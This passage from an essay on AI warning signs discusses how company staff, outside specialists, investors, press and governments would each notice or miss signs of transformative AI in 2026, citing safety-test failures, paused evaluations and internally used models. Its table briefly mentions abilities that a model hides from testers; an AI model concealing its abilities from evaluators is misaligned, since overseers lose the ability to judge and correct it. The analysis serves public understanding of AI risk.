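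Employees of AI companies have seen more but have not stopped either. In September, Fortune (2026) quoted the view that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in a post that month that AI development was becoming too fast to keep safe.

Unlike the students in the smoke-filled room, the companies know that the others are worried, because their leaders say so in public. They would learn nothing new from a fire alarm, and each would still lose customers by stopping alone. Yudkowsky's theory explains why people hesitate to speak first, but the obstacle in 2026 looks more like competition than embarrassment. A binding rule on every company would deal with that better than a clearer sign would.

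Concern has led to some action. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some evaluations while they added safeguards. OpenAI adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic delayed the start of one model's training to improve security. Grace would expect partial steps like these, and it isn't clear that they are keeping up with the models.

### What each group would probably see

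The table is a judgment based on how each group learned of the events of 2025 and 2026.

| Observers | Signs they would probably see | Signs they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of the leading companies | Faster research, failed safety tests, abilities of unreleased models | Abilities that nobody has thought to test for or that a model hides, and competitors' secret work |
| Outside specialists | Abilities of released models, solved research problems, published evaluations | Faster research inside companies, until someone discloses it |
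| Firms and investors | Revenue, spending, risks described in securities filings | Dangers that don't affect sales |
| Press and public | New products, accidents, lost jobs, public resignations | Gradual or technical changes, unless an outsider puts a simple number on them |
| Governments | Reported incidents, results from their own testing institutes | How soon an ability will arrive, and work in countries without disclosure rules |

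A simple number helps people notice a warning sign. When METR published its finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, general news outlets covered it the same day, as in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The press missed the transformer in 2017 partly because nobody could have summed it up in a simple number.

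The historical miss rates carry over only in part, because they measure whether people saw that a technology would matter. The 5 to 20 percent rate for technologies that every group overlooked hardly applies to AI as a whole, since every group has already recognized it, but it may still apply to individual advances within AI. The 15 to 45 percent rate for investors carries over even less, because it covers products that had already reached the market, and investors have been putting large sums into AI for years.

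For outside specialists and governments, the bigger risk is misjudging the timing, where the record is worse. Only 35 percent of the long-range forecasts that Mullins checked came close enough to the right date, and recent forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. Governments also need time to pass laws after they notice the signs.

Secrecy makes the historical rates even less useful. A model that a company uses only internally has not been introduced in the way older inventions were, so no count of missed technologies would include it. It now seems very unlikely that transformative AI could arrive without any group expecting it. It is much more likely that the public and most governments would learn of a decisive advance only after a company had used it for months, as they did with the faster research at Anthropic.
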